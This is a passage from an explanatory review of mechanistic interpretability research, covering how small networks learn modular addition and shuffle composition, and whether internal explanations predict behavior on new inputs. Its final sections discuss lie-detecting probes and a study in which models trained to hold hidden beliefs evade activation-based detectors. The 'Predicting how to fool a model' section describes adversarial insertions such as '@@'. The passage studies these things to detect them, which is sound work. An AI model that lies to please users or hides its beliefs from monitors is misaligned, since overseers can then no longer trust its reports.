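In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got the training pairs right but needed about 10,000 passes through them to get the rest right, a pattern called grokking.

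According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. The network then scores each possible answer c:

score = cos(angle of a + angle of b − angle of c)

The right answer scores 1, but the answer 2 scores nearly as high, at 0.87. A second clock, with a hand that moves 150 degrees per hour, helps to separate them.

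| Possible answer | 30 degrees per hour | 150 degrees per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The real network used five such clocks, or frequencies, out of 56 possible ones. The formula with these five frequencies explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. The network did much worse when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five from the output, and slightly better when they removed everything else.

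They used the five frequencies to track what the network was doing earlier in training. To do this, they calculated two versions of the loss, a measure of error that falls as the network gives the right answers higher probabilities. For the restricted loss, they kept only the part of the output at the five frequencies, to see how well the rule worked alone. For the excluded loss, they removed that part and tested the network on its training pairs. A memorized table doesn't depend on a few frequencies, so a network that relied on one should do almost as well without them.

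| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorized the training pairs. It then gradually came to rely on the rule, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy improved only in the last phase, thousands of passes after the rule had begun to form, when the network lost what remained of the memorized table. Training favored this loss because it penalized large weights, and the rule needed less weight than the table. The two measures showed the shift to the rule earlier, but they require knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

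Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they hadn't explained how the MLP block produces the values the algorithm needs. That paper supplies an explanation, with a formal proof.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other had constant attention, so it always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the standard transformer used the clock algorithm.

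They called the other network's algorithm the pizza. It averages the positions of the two numbers, which gives a point inside the circle. On our clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 is near the center, in the direction of 15 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, the position of 1. The score is the clock's score multiplied by the point's distance from the center:

pizza score = |cos(half the angle between a and b)| × clock score

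The multiplier makes the two algorithms give different scores to the same right answer.

| Sum | Clock's score for the right answer | Pizza's score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the center of the circle, which gives no direction. A pizza network needs several circles so that some can handle the pairs that others can't. With one circle, the constant-attention network was right on 32.8 percent of pairs, and with three it was right on 91.4 percent.

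The constant-attention network's score for the right answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were, which exposed how it differed from the standard network. Zhong and colleagues compared how much the scores varied among pairs with the same difference to how much they varied overall. The ratio was 0.17 for this network and 0.85 for the standard one. They also nudged the internal representation of each input number and compared the effects on the output. In the constant-attention network, the effects were almost identical (a cosine similarity of 0.99), as we would expect if the network only averages the two numbers. In the standard network, the similarity was 0.33.

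Most of the evidence for the clock algorithm would have looked the same in a network that used the pizza algorithm. Both algorithms put the numbers on circles, produce periodic activations and depend on a few frequencies, so removing those frequencies ruins both. The clock formula explained about 75 percent of the variance in the pizza network's scores, which might seem like a good fit if we didn't know that the pizza formula explained 99 percent.

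### Is the clock a pizza too?

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that clock and pizza networks use the same algorithm after all. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza, and grouped the neurons in each by frequency. For each pair of numbers, they recorded the inputs to all the neurons in a group and plotted them as one point. A clock should produce a thin circle, because only the sum of the two numbers matters, while a pizza should produce a filled disc, because the distance between them matters too. Both networks produced filled discs.

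They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The results for standard and constant attention differed by only about 0.02 on their scale, while each differed from those for a simpler network with no attention by 0.10 to 0.12. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally in practice.

The earlier measurements are compatible with this result, because Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores, while the discs come from the inputs to the first layer of neurons. Two networks could start in the same way but differ in how much the distance between the numbers affects the output. Whether we call that one algorithm or two depends on how much detail we want the word "algorithm" to cover. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, from October 2026, still uses the older description of the standard network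 as a clock.

### Shuffling five cards

A longer dispute concerns a harder kind of arithmetic. Imagine five cards in a row. There are 120 ways to rearrange, or shuffle, them. One shuffle followed by another always amounts to a single shuffle, every shuffle can be undone, and one of the 120 leaves all the cards where they are. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group. (The numbers on a clock form a group too, under addition.)

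The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as applying both in order. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses this task, with 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs for training and the other 8,640 for testing. Every shuffle in the test pairs also appears in the training pairs, but in different combinations.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks with matrices, which are grids of numbers. We can write any shuffle of five cards as a five-by-five grid, so that multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. The sum of the numbers on a grid's diagonal, called its trace, is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place.

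We can test a possible answer by performing both shuffles and then undoing the answer. All five cards return to their places if the answer is right, giving a trace of 5, while at most three do if it is wrong. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each answer based on the trace.

The network doesn't need the full grid. Mathematicians can split it into smaller pieces, and they call a piece that can't be split further an irreducible representation. The main network in the study used two of these. The standard representation has four rows and four columns. The sign representation is a single number that shows whether a shuffle amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps.

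The evidence was strong:

- The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the network's scores for all 120 answers.
- The same two representations accounted for nearly all of the weights that read the inputs.
- Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix for the combined shuffle raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Random guessing gives about 4.8.

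In 50 training runs, networks often learned larger representations, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected them to prefer smaller ones, which they considered simpler. The networks also learned the standard representation much more often than another whose matrices were the same size, and the matrix account did not explain why.

### Blocks of shuffles

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks with the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Of the 120 shuffles, 24 leave the card in position 5 where it is, another 24 move it to position 1, another 24 to position 2, and so on. These equal-sized blocks are called cosets, and the 120 shuffles can also be divided into cosets in other ways.

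In the new account, each neuron detects whether the combined shuffle belongs to a certain coset, such as the set of shuffles that move the card in position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position j, and the second moves the card in position k to position 1. If j and k are equal, the combined shuffle moves the card from 5 to 1.

The neuron has a number for each position, such as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. It subtracts the number for k from the number for j, which gives 0 exactly when the two positions match. It then passes on positive results and turns negative ones into 0. If the neuron is active, the card certainly didn't go from 5 to 1, but we can't be sure when it is inactive, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together, the 25 combinations of starting and final positions identify the shuffle.

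Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. In most neurons, the values hardly varied within a coset. They then removed the neurons that didn't fit this pattern from the five-card networks, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128. They also made changes to test the details of the account:

| Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.99% |
| Reverse the sign of both shuffles' contributions | 100% |
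| Reverse the sign of only one | 0% |
| Let neurons turn negative results into positive ones | 100%, with lower loss |

The last result is the most striking. A negative value also shows that the positions don't match, so a neuron that keeps negative values should work better, and it did. Stander and colleagues saw nothing in the matrix account that would predict this. They also found no sign that the neurons multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues, however, had reported extracting the matrices from the activations.

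### Two explanations of one score

The first explanation fit so well because counting shared cosets and computing the trace always give the same number here. Suppose the right answer puts the cards in the order 2 1 3 4 5, and a wrong answer puts them in the order 2 1 3 5 4. The orders agree in three positions, so the two shuffles share three cosets of the kind in our example. If we perform the right shuffle and then undo the wrong one, three cards return to their places, so the trace is also 3.

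A network that counts cosets will therefore produce scores that match the trace, even if it never multiplies a matrix. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection. The scores did match the traces, and would have on all 14,400 pairs, but that couldn't show which of the two accounts was right. Removing the important parts of the network couldn't show this either, because the accounts largely agree on which parts those are.

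The coset account also had gaps. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each neuron uses only one irreducible representation. The coset account only partly explains this, because a neuron that is constant on cosets could easily mix several.

| Observation | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| The scores follow the trace | Expected | Expected |
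| Removing the parts identified ruins performance | Expected | Expected |
| Each neuron uses one irreducible representation | Expected | Partly explained |
| Each neuron is nearly constant within cosets | Not expected | Expected |

### A third account, with guarantees

Wu and colleagues found a structure that has both properties. It is easiest to picture with four cards, one at each corner of a tetrahedron (a pyramid with four triangular sides). Every shuffle then corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto each other. A matrix describes this movement, and the corners show which card goes where. With five cards, the shape has five corners and needs four dimensions, so the matrices in the standard representation have four rows and four columns.

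In this account, the numbers that a neuron assigns to the five positions come from measuring how far each corner of the shape lies along a line drawn through it, which gives values such as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The coset account doesn't specify these numbers or how to weight the neurons' outputs. Wu and colleagues found that a complete set has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of corners, and that all of these neurons use the same line. The score therefore depends only on how a possible answer differs from the right one, whichever two shuffles the network received.

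This also explains the failed prediction. The standard representation needs a set of five corners, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other representation of the same size needs at least ten corners and 100 neurons. Ranking the representations by number of corners gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments. Wu and colleagues knew that order beforehand, but they couldn't have adjusted the numbers of corners to fit it, because the group determines those numbers.

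They then followed Gross and colleagues in trying to use explanations to prove how accurate each of 100 new networks was. They built one proof method from the coset account and one from their own, but none from the matrix account, which doesn't specify how the neurons multiply the matrices.

The coset method guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for every network. The corner method guaranteed 50.4 percent on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every pair. Its guarantees were near 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 for the others. Inspection showed that 55 of the networks fit the corner account, with an average guarantee of 91.7 percent. In the other 45, either the neurons didn't all measure along the same line or some pairs of corners were missing.

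Because such proofs assume the worst case, a guarantee of 0 percent doesn't refute an explanation. All the networks were highly accurate, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made the coset method more pessimistic than necessary. But the low guarantees led them to the 45 networks that they didn't yet understand. The earlier evidence couldn't have singled these out, because all the networks had the properties that Chughtai, Stander and their colleagues had documented.

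They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account couldn't be true. The results went in the same direction as before. So a network can respond to these interventions as the coset account predicts even when the account is wrong about that network.

### Attempts to unify the accounts

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to unify the clock, pizza and coset explanations. On a 12-hour clock, the lists 1, 4, 7, 10 and 1, 5, 9 are both cosets, and an answer that is in both must be 1. A prime number such as 59 has no useful cosets, but a neuron can still respond to numbers that are close together on its own circle. McCracken and colleagues call these groups approximate cosets and argue that networks find the answer by combining several of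 them.

McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons in networks with one to four layers with idealized waves that fit this description, and accuracy usually didn't fall. The description covers so many networks partly because it leaves out how they compute each approximate coset. They treat the clock and the pizza as two ways of carrying out the same plan. They tested the description only on modular addition, and its extension to all groups is a conjecture.

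They also treat Stander and colleagues' work as a refutation of the matrix account, but *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) builds on that account. The number of corners explains which representations are common, but nobody can yet predict which ones a particular network will learn, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem.

### When the method creates the pattern

Researchers have also revised their view of networks that multiply. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a network trained on modular multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, whereas networks trained on addition use only a few. Multiplication therefore seemed to need a different and messier algorithm.

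*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3<sup>0</sup> to 3<sup>5</sup> are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 and 3, and look up 3<sup>5</sup>, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If we list the numbers in the order of these powers instead of by size, multiplication becomes addition on a clock, and the network turns out to use only a few frequencies. The earlier measurement was accurate, but it looked messy because the analysis listed the numbers by size.

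Even a correct explanation of a small network may not apply to a large one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes three months after October, it first computes 10 + 3 = 13 by ordinary base-10 addition and then converts 13 to January, rather than adding on a 12-hour clock in a single step. The addition step uses periodic features like those in the small networks, so finding such features in Llama wouldn't have shown that it adds on a 12-hour clock.

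## Can knowledge of a model's internals predict its behavior on new kinds of input?

An explanation that describes the mechanism behind a behavior should let us predict what a network will do on a kind of input nobody has tried. This is probably the hardest test of an explanation.

A forecast can also decide between explanations that fit every familiar input equally well. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where a doctor has to be either "el doctor" or "la doctora". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean that the model guesses gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. Sentences like those in the training data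 can't settle the question, but others can:

| Sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost his stethoscope. | Active | Active |
| The doctor lost her stethoscope. | Active | Inactive |
| The nurse lost his stethoscope. | Inactive | Active |

If the neuron is active on all three sentences, both explanations are wrong. Lee and colleagues consider prediction the strongest form of evaluation and argue that we need it before we can decide whether to change the neuron. Their example is hypothetical, but researchers have run experiments with the same structure.

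### Two rules for parentheses

Li and colleagues made forecasts for the 270 small transformers they had trained to classify strings of parentheses. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point from left to right.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
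|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | Accept | Accept | Training |
| ) ) | Reject | Reject | Training |
| ) ( | Accept | Reject | Only in the final test |

In the final test, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule does, and 28 rejected at least 90 percent, as the nesting rule does. Another 18 used a shortcut, accepting strings that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gives the wrong answer on half of those that break both rules. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

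To predict which rule a network would follow, they looked at its attention at the end of familiar strings. In "( ) ) )", closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from the third position on, so the last two positions violate the nesting rule. Some attention heads consistently gave more attention to violating positions than to the others, or the reverse. A network that only counts doesn't need to distinguish these positions, so networks with such heads seemed likely to follow the nesting rule.

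Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head.

Li and colleagues tested whether they could make the same forecast without looking inside the networks. They compared forecasts based on attention with forecasts based only on the settings used to train each network, such as its number of layers. The scores below give the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen network from the nesting group above a randomly chosen network from outside it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

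| Basis of the forecast | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Studying a network's attention helped forecast its behavior when the settings were new, but when they were familiar, knowing only how the network had been trained gave better forecasts. General statistics, such as how much attention fell on the last tenth of the string, gave slightly better forecasts than the heads that track violations, even though nobody had designed those statistics with the nesting rule in mind.

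A second experiment avoids the problem of settings by using the same ones for all 79 of its language models. The models learned to turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move the main auxiliary verb to the front and produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that simply moves the first auxiliary would start with "Doesn't". In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules gave the same answer. Some models had an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences, and the presence of this head predicted which rule a model would follow on new sentences, with a score of 0.76.

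### Does a good predictor have to be a cause?

Li and colleagues then tested whether the parentheses networks used these attention patterns by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier positions. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but behavior on the test strings often changed considerably. The effects on familiar and test strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Someone who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. The networks may have had backup circuits that worked on those strings but failed on others.

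Some of the patterns even seemed to suppress the rule they predicted. One type of head always attends more to violating positions. Another type, called sign-matching, does so only if the last position in the string is a violation. The test strings have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so their last position is never a violation, and sign-matching heads attend more to non-violating positions. Networks with either type of head tended to follow the nesting rule, but ablating attention made networks with the first type follow it less and networks with sign-matching heads follow it more.

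To find the heads that suppress the rule, the researchers sorted heads by their behavior on the test strings, but the forecasts used only familiar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the test strings. When the researchers instead sorted heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. So the forecasts didn't necessarily depend on heads that suppress the rule. In the question experiment, ablating the predictive heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues accordingly describe their finding as proof that prediction and ablation can conflict, not as a general result.

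Li and colleagues still argue that predicting behavior is a worthwhile goal in itself. Geneticists have found that red hair correlates with differences in how people respond to painkillers, and a correlation like this can be useful even though hair color has no effect on the drug. Philosophers call this attitude instrumentalism, the view that we should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether the things it describes are real. Li and colleagues also point out that interventions can mislead, because editing one gene can disturb unrelated processes in a cell, and removing one part of a network can have similarly complicated effects.

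The main argument against relying on correlations is that they can disappear when conditions change. If a new training method produced the same attention patterns in networks that only count, the forecasts would fail, and we couldn't have foreseen this from the old data. We would also need many networks to discover such a correlation, while a company that wants to understand its latest model may have only one. And a predictor that doesn't cause a behavior can be the wrong part to change when we want to fix that behavior. If we tried to weaken the nesting rule by disabling a head that suppresses it, we would strengthen the rule.

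Much of this disagreement goes away if we specify which explanation we are testing. A correct forecast supports the claim that the network's algorithm follows the nesting rule. It gives much less support to the claim that a specific part of the network, such as one head, carries out the rule, because the heads could be a side effect of learning it, which is one possibility Li and colleagues suggest.

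### Predicting a model's mistakes

Internal causes seem to be more useful for telling which of a single model's answers are wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used interchange interventions to find the internal variables that caused the model's correct answers on familiar prompts, then checked whether it still computed those variables on unfamiliar ones.

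Their method, counterfactual simulation, is easiest to follow on the indirect object task, where the model has to choose between two names. The variable is the position of the right name, first or second:

1. Run the model on a new prompt and note which name it gives, for example the first.
2. Copy the state of the position variable into the model's run on a familiar prompt that it answers correctly.
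3. Check whether the model now gives the first name in the familiar prompt.
4. Repeat this with other familiar prompts and average the results.

If the swap usually works, the model probably answered the new prompt by its normal method, so the answer is likely to be right. If the swap fails, the model may have reached its answer some other way. The procedure doesn't require examples of wrong answers.

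Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's confidence in its answer and with an ordinary probe trained on activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

| Task and change | Prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, names in another language | Familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
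| | Changed | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | Familiar | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| | Changed | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | Familiar | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | Changed | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

On the price task, the probe was the best of the three on familiar prompts, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency format changed. It had probably learned something that correlated with correct answers in one format. Across ten such tests, counterfactual simulation did best in eight, and its average score was about 14 percent higher than that of earlier methods.

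This kind of prediction works only if researchers already have a good account of the model's algorithm. For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, they knew little more than how the model handles the multiple-choice format. On familiar MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor than the simulation. A successful intervention doesn't always lead to good predictions. Some variables in early layers controlled the output almost perfectly but predicted mistakes poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it makes an error later.

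These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues because the two groups made different kinds of predictions. In the parentheses study, Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to predict which networks would follow a rule. Huang and colleagues had to run the model on each new prompt before they could predict whether its answer was right. Their method is useful when the correct answers are unknown, but we can't use it to predict in advance where the model will fail.

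Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, looks for a more general warning sign. A model that uses a different method for every input length would eventually run out of capacity, so it should fail beyond some length. A model that uses one circuit for the whole task should generalize better. To check whether a model uses the same circuit on two versions of a task, Sun ranks the model's connections for each version by how much the average error rises without them, then compares the rankings. The main experiment tested Gemma-2-2B on addition problems with one to eight digits in each number, covering all 64 combinations of lengths.

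The rankings fell into roughly five groups. Problems with a longer first number, such as 4,321 + 56, used somewhat different circuits from problems with a longer second number, such as 56 + 4,321. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percent, although the order of the numbers doesn't change the sum. Sun concludes that the model hasn't fully learned that it can swap the two numbers.

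This is an association, not yet a forecast, because the circuit for each combination came from problems of that same kind. It would be a forecast if we could use circuits from short numbers to predict how well the model does on long ones. Makou and colleagues' experiments on rare and common words are also a reason for caution, since circuits that looked quite different turned out to perform the same function. Sun did find a general pattern that a list of accuracies wouldn't show. Accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer within a group of similar circuits, but changed sharply between groups.

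### Predicting how to fool a model

Some explanations imply a specific failure that we can try to cause. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the limit was 50 characters per line, the current line had 42, and the next word was "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model predicted a line break. When the next word was "tin", which would bring the line to only 46, the model continued the line.

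According to Gurnee and colleagues, several attention heads together count the characters since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines, and the model combines the result with the length of the next word. To test the role of the count, the researchers replaced the model's representation of it with the average representation for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

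The researchers then looked at the important heads in other kinds of text. In listings of changes to computer code, heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to the marker "@@". This makes sense because the part of the line that matters may begin after the marker. The researchers predicted that "@@" would have the same effect where it didn't belong, and inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, as predicted, and it disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion.

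The researchers also tried 180 pairs of characters to see whether any odd insertion would disrupt the line break as "@@" did. Most had only a moderate effect, but a few were highly disruptive, including ">>" and "}}". The researchers had predicted only "@@" and found the others by trying them. The other pairs still support the explanation to some extent, because those that diverted the heads' attention most tended to disrupt the line break most. But the counting algorithm alone wouldn't have led anyone to "@@", which the researchers found by watching the same heads in a different kind of text.

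Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) derived two failures more directly from an algorithm. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models at OpenAI on Python code, with nearly all the weights fixed at zero so that each unit had few connections and the models' circuits were easier to trace. One task was to close a list with "]", or with "]]" if the list was inside another.

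The circuit they found doesn't really count brackets. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head treats a high average as a sign of nesting. We can see the problem with some invented numbers. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the model writes "]]" when the average is above 0.15:

| Code before the closing bracket | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model writes |
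|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ], correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]], correct |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]], wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ], wrong |

Both failures occurred in the real model. A stray bracket in a comment made it close a simple list as if it were nested, and it closed long nested lists as if they were simple. The second failure occurred in the isolated circuit, the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability.

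The ordinary models may use the same averaging method. But someone who had never looked inside a model might also guess that it would lose track of brackets in a long list. As a list got longer, the signal that the circuit uses for depth weakened, and the model's errors closely followed this decline. That detail would be hard to guess, so it gives the explanation more support.

We can't infer from successful examples like these how often such forecasts succeed. An explanation can also imply failures that never happen. For example, the simplified copies of the bracket-matching transformer failed on patterns that the original handled well. To measure a success rate, researchers would need to write down all their forecasts before testing and report the wrong ones too.

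### Truth probes and the word "not"

Probes have a longer record of failure on new kinds of input. In 2023, researchers reported that a probe could read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. They trained it on statements about some topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested it on a topic left out of training, such as animals. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with the 30B version of LLaMA and got similarly good results. They then changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

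| Layer of the model | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so the probes in the middle column did worse than chance. A probe that completely ignored the word "not" and scored 82 percent on the original statements would have scored 18 percent on the negated ones. The actual scores are between 18 and 50 percent, which suggests that the probes mostly responded to something else that correlated with truth in the training statements, such as how familiar a combination of words was.

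For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the original versions of the scientific facts. The probes then did only slightly better than guessing. The earlier test did hold out topics, but its sentences had the same form as the training sentences. *Truth is Universal* later reported a classifier that separates simple true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy, so the probes' failure in 2023 doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations.

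*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that probes built from sparse autoencoder features generally did worse on new kinds of input than ordinary probes trained directly on the activations. The comparison used eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for example in language. Researchers had hoped the features would make probes more robust, because a feature with a clear meaning should keep that meaning in new text.

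One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A language model had described one feature as responding to "mentions of living rooms", and the feature identified the phrase with a score of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was less active in all of them than in English, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English but overstated how well the feature would respond to the same meaning in other languages.

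The researchers also tested whether the probes failed because they included irrelevant features. They had a language model rank the features by relevance, based on their descriptions, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. In the living-room task, this improved the score by only 0.024, so most of the failure came from features that seemed relevant but didn't work in the new setting.

### Which probes transfer?

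*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a math problem, and the probe also worked well on problems from a different dataset. It transferred from school problems to olympiad problems and from olympiad problems to school problems, with a slightly larger gap in the second direction. The two datasets differ greatly in difficulty, but both consist of math problems.

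*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used probes to read the positions of animals from an image model's activations, then tested the probes on scenes drawn in another visual style. The predicted and real positions had a rank correlation of about 0.76. When the image model had random weights, the correlation fell to zero or below, so training must have produced position information that doesn't depend on the style. In the new style, the probes still put the positions in roughly the right order, but they lost the scale, so the coordinates were far off.

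How well a probe works on new kinds of input can depend heavily on its training data. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict the length of a model's answer. It counted a probe as transferring if its predictions beat always guessing the new dataset's median length. Probes trained on natural text did so in 29 of 44 tests. Probes trained on artificial tasks, such as counting, did so in 2 of 28, and both successes came from training on counting up and testing on counting down. They failed all 22 tests on natural text. An artificial task makes an experiment easier to control, but a probe can learn a clue that exists only in that task.

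A probe can also tend to rank true and false statements in the wrong order when it is tested on a new kind of input. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of true and false statements, but they failed to detect lies told to please the user and another kind that the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank the true and false ones in the wrong order. A probe trained on all the types together worked on all of them. This shows that a single direction can separate truth from falsehood across those types, but it doesn't show how the probe would do on a kind of lie missing from its training data.

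Even large and varied training sets don't remove the problem. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 29 datasets to judge the intent behind a prompt. The probes scored 0.998 on new prompts from the same datasets, but when the researchers held out one dataset at a time, the best type of probe averaged 0.918. The researchers concluded that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and superficial traits of the datasets. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found a similar drop for probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Probes on raw activations lost much of their advantage on new datasets, while simpler measures based on the model's output probabilities kept more of their accuracy.

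These failures matter most for models that might hide what they believe, because developers can't collect examples of every way a model might lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and found that the detectors worked better on more capable models. But detectors based on activations did much worse on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs. The best detector on those models was a language model that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison somewhat favored this detector, because Cooney had used the same written reasoning to verify what the 13 models believed.
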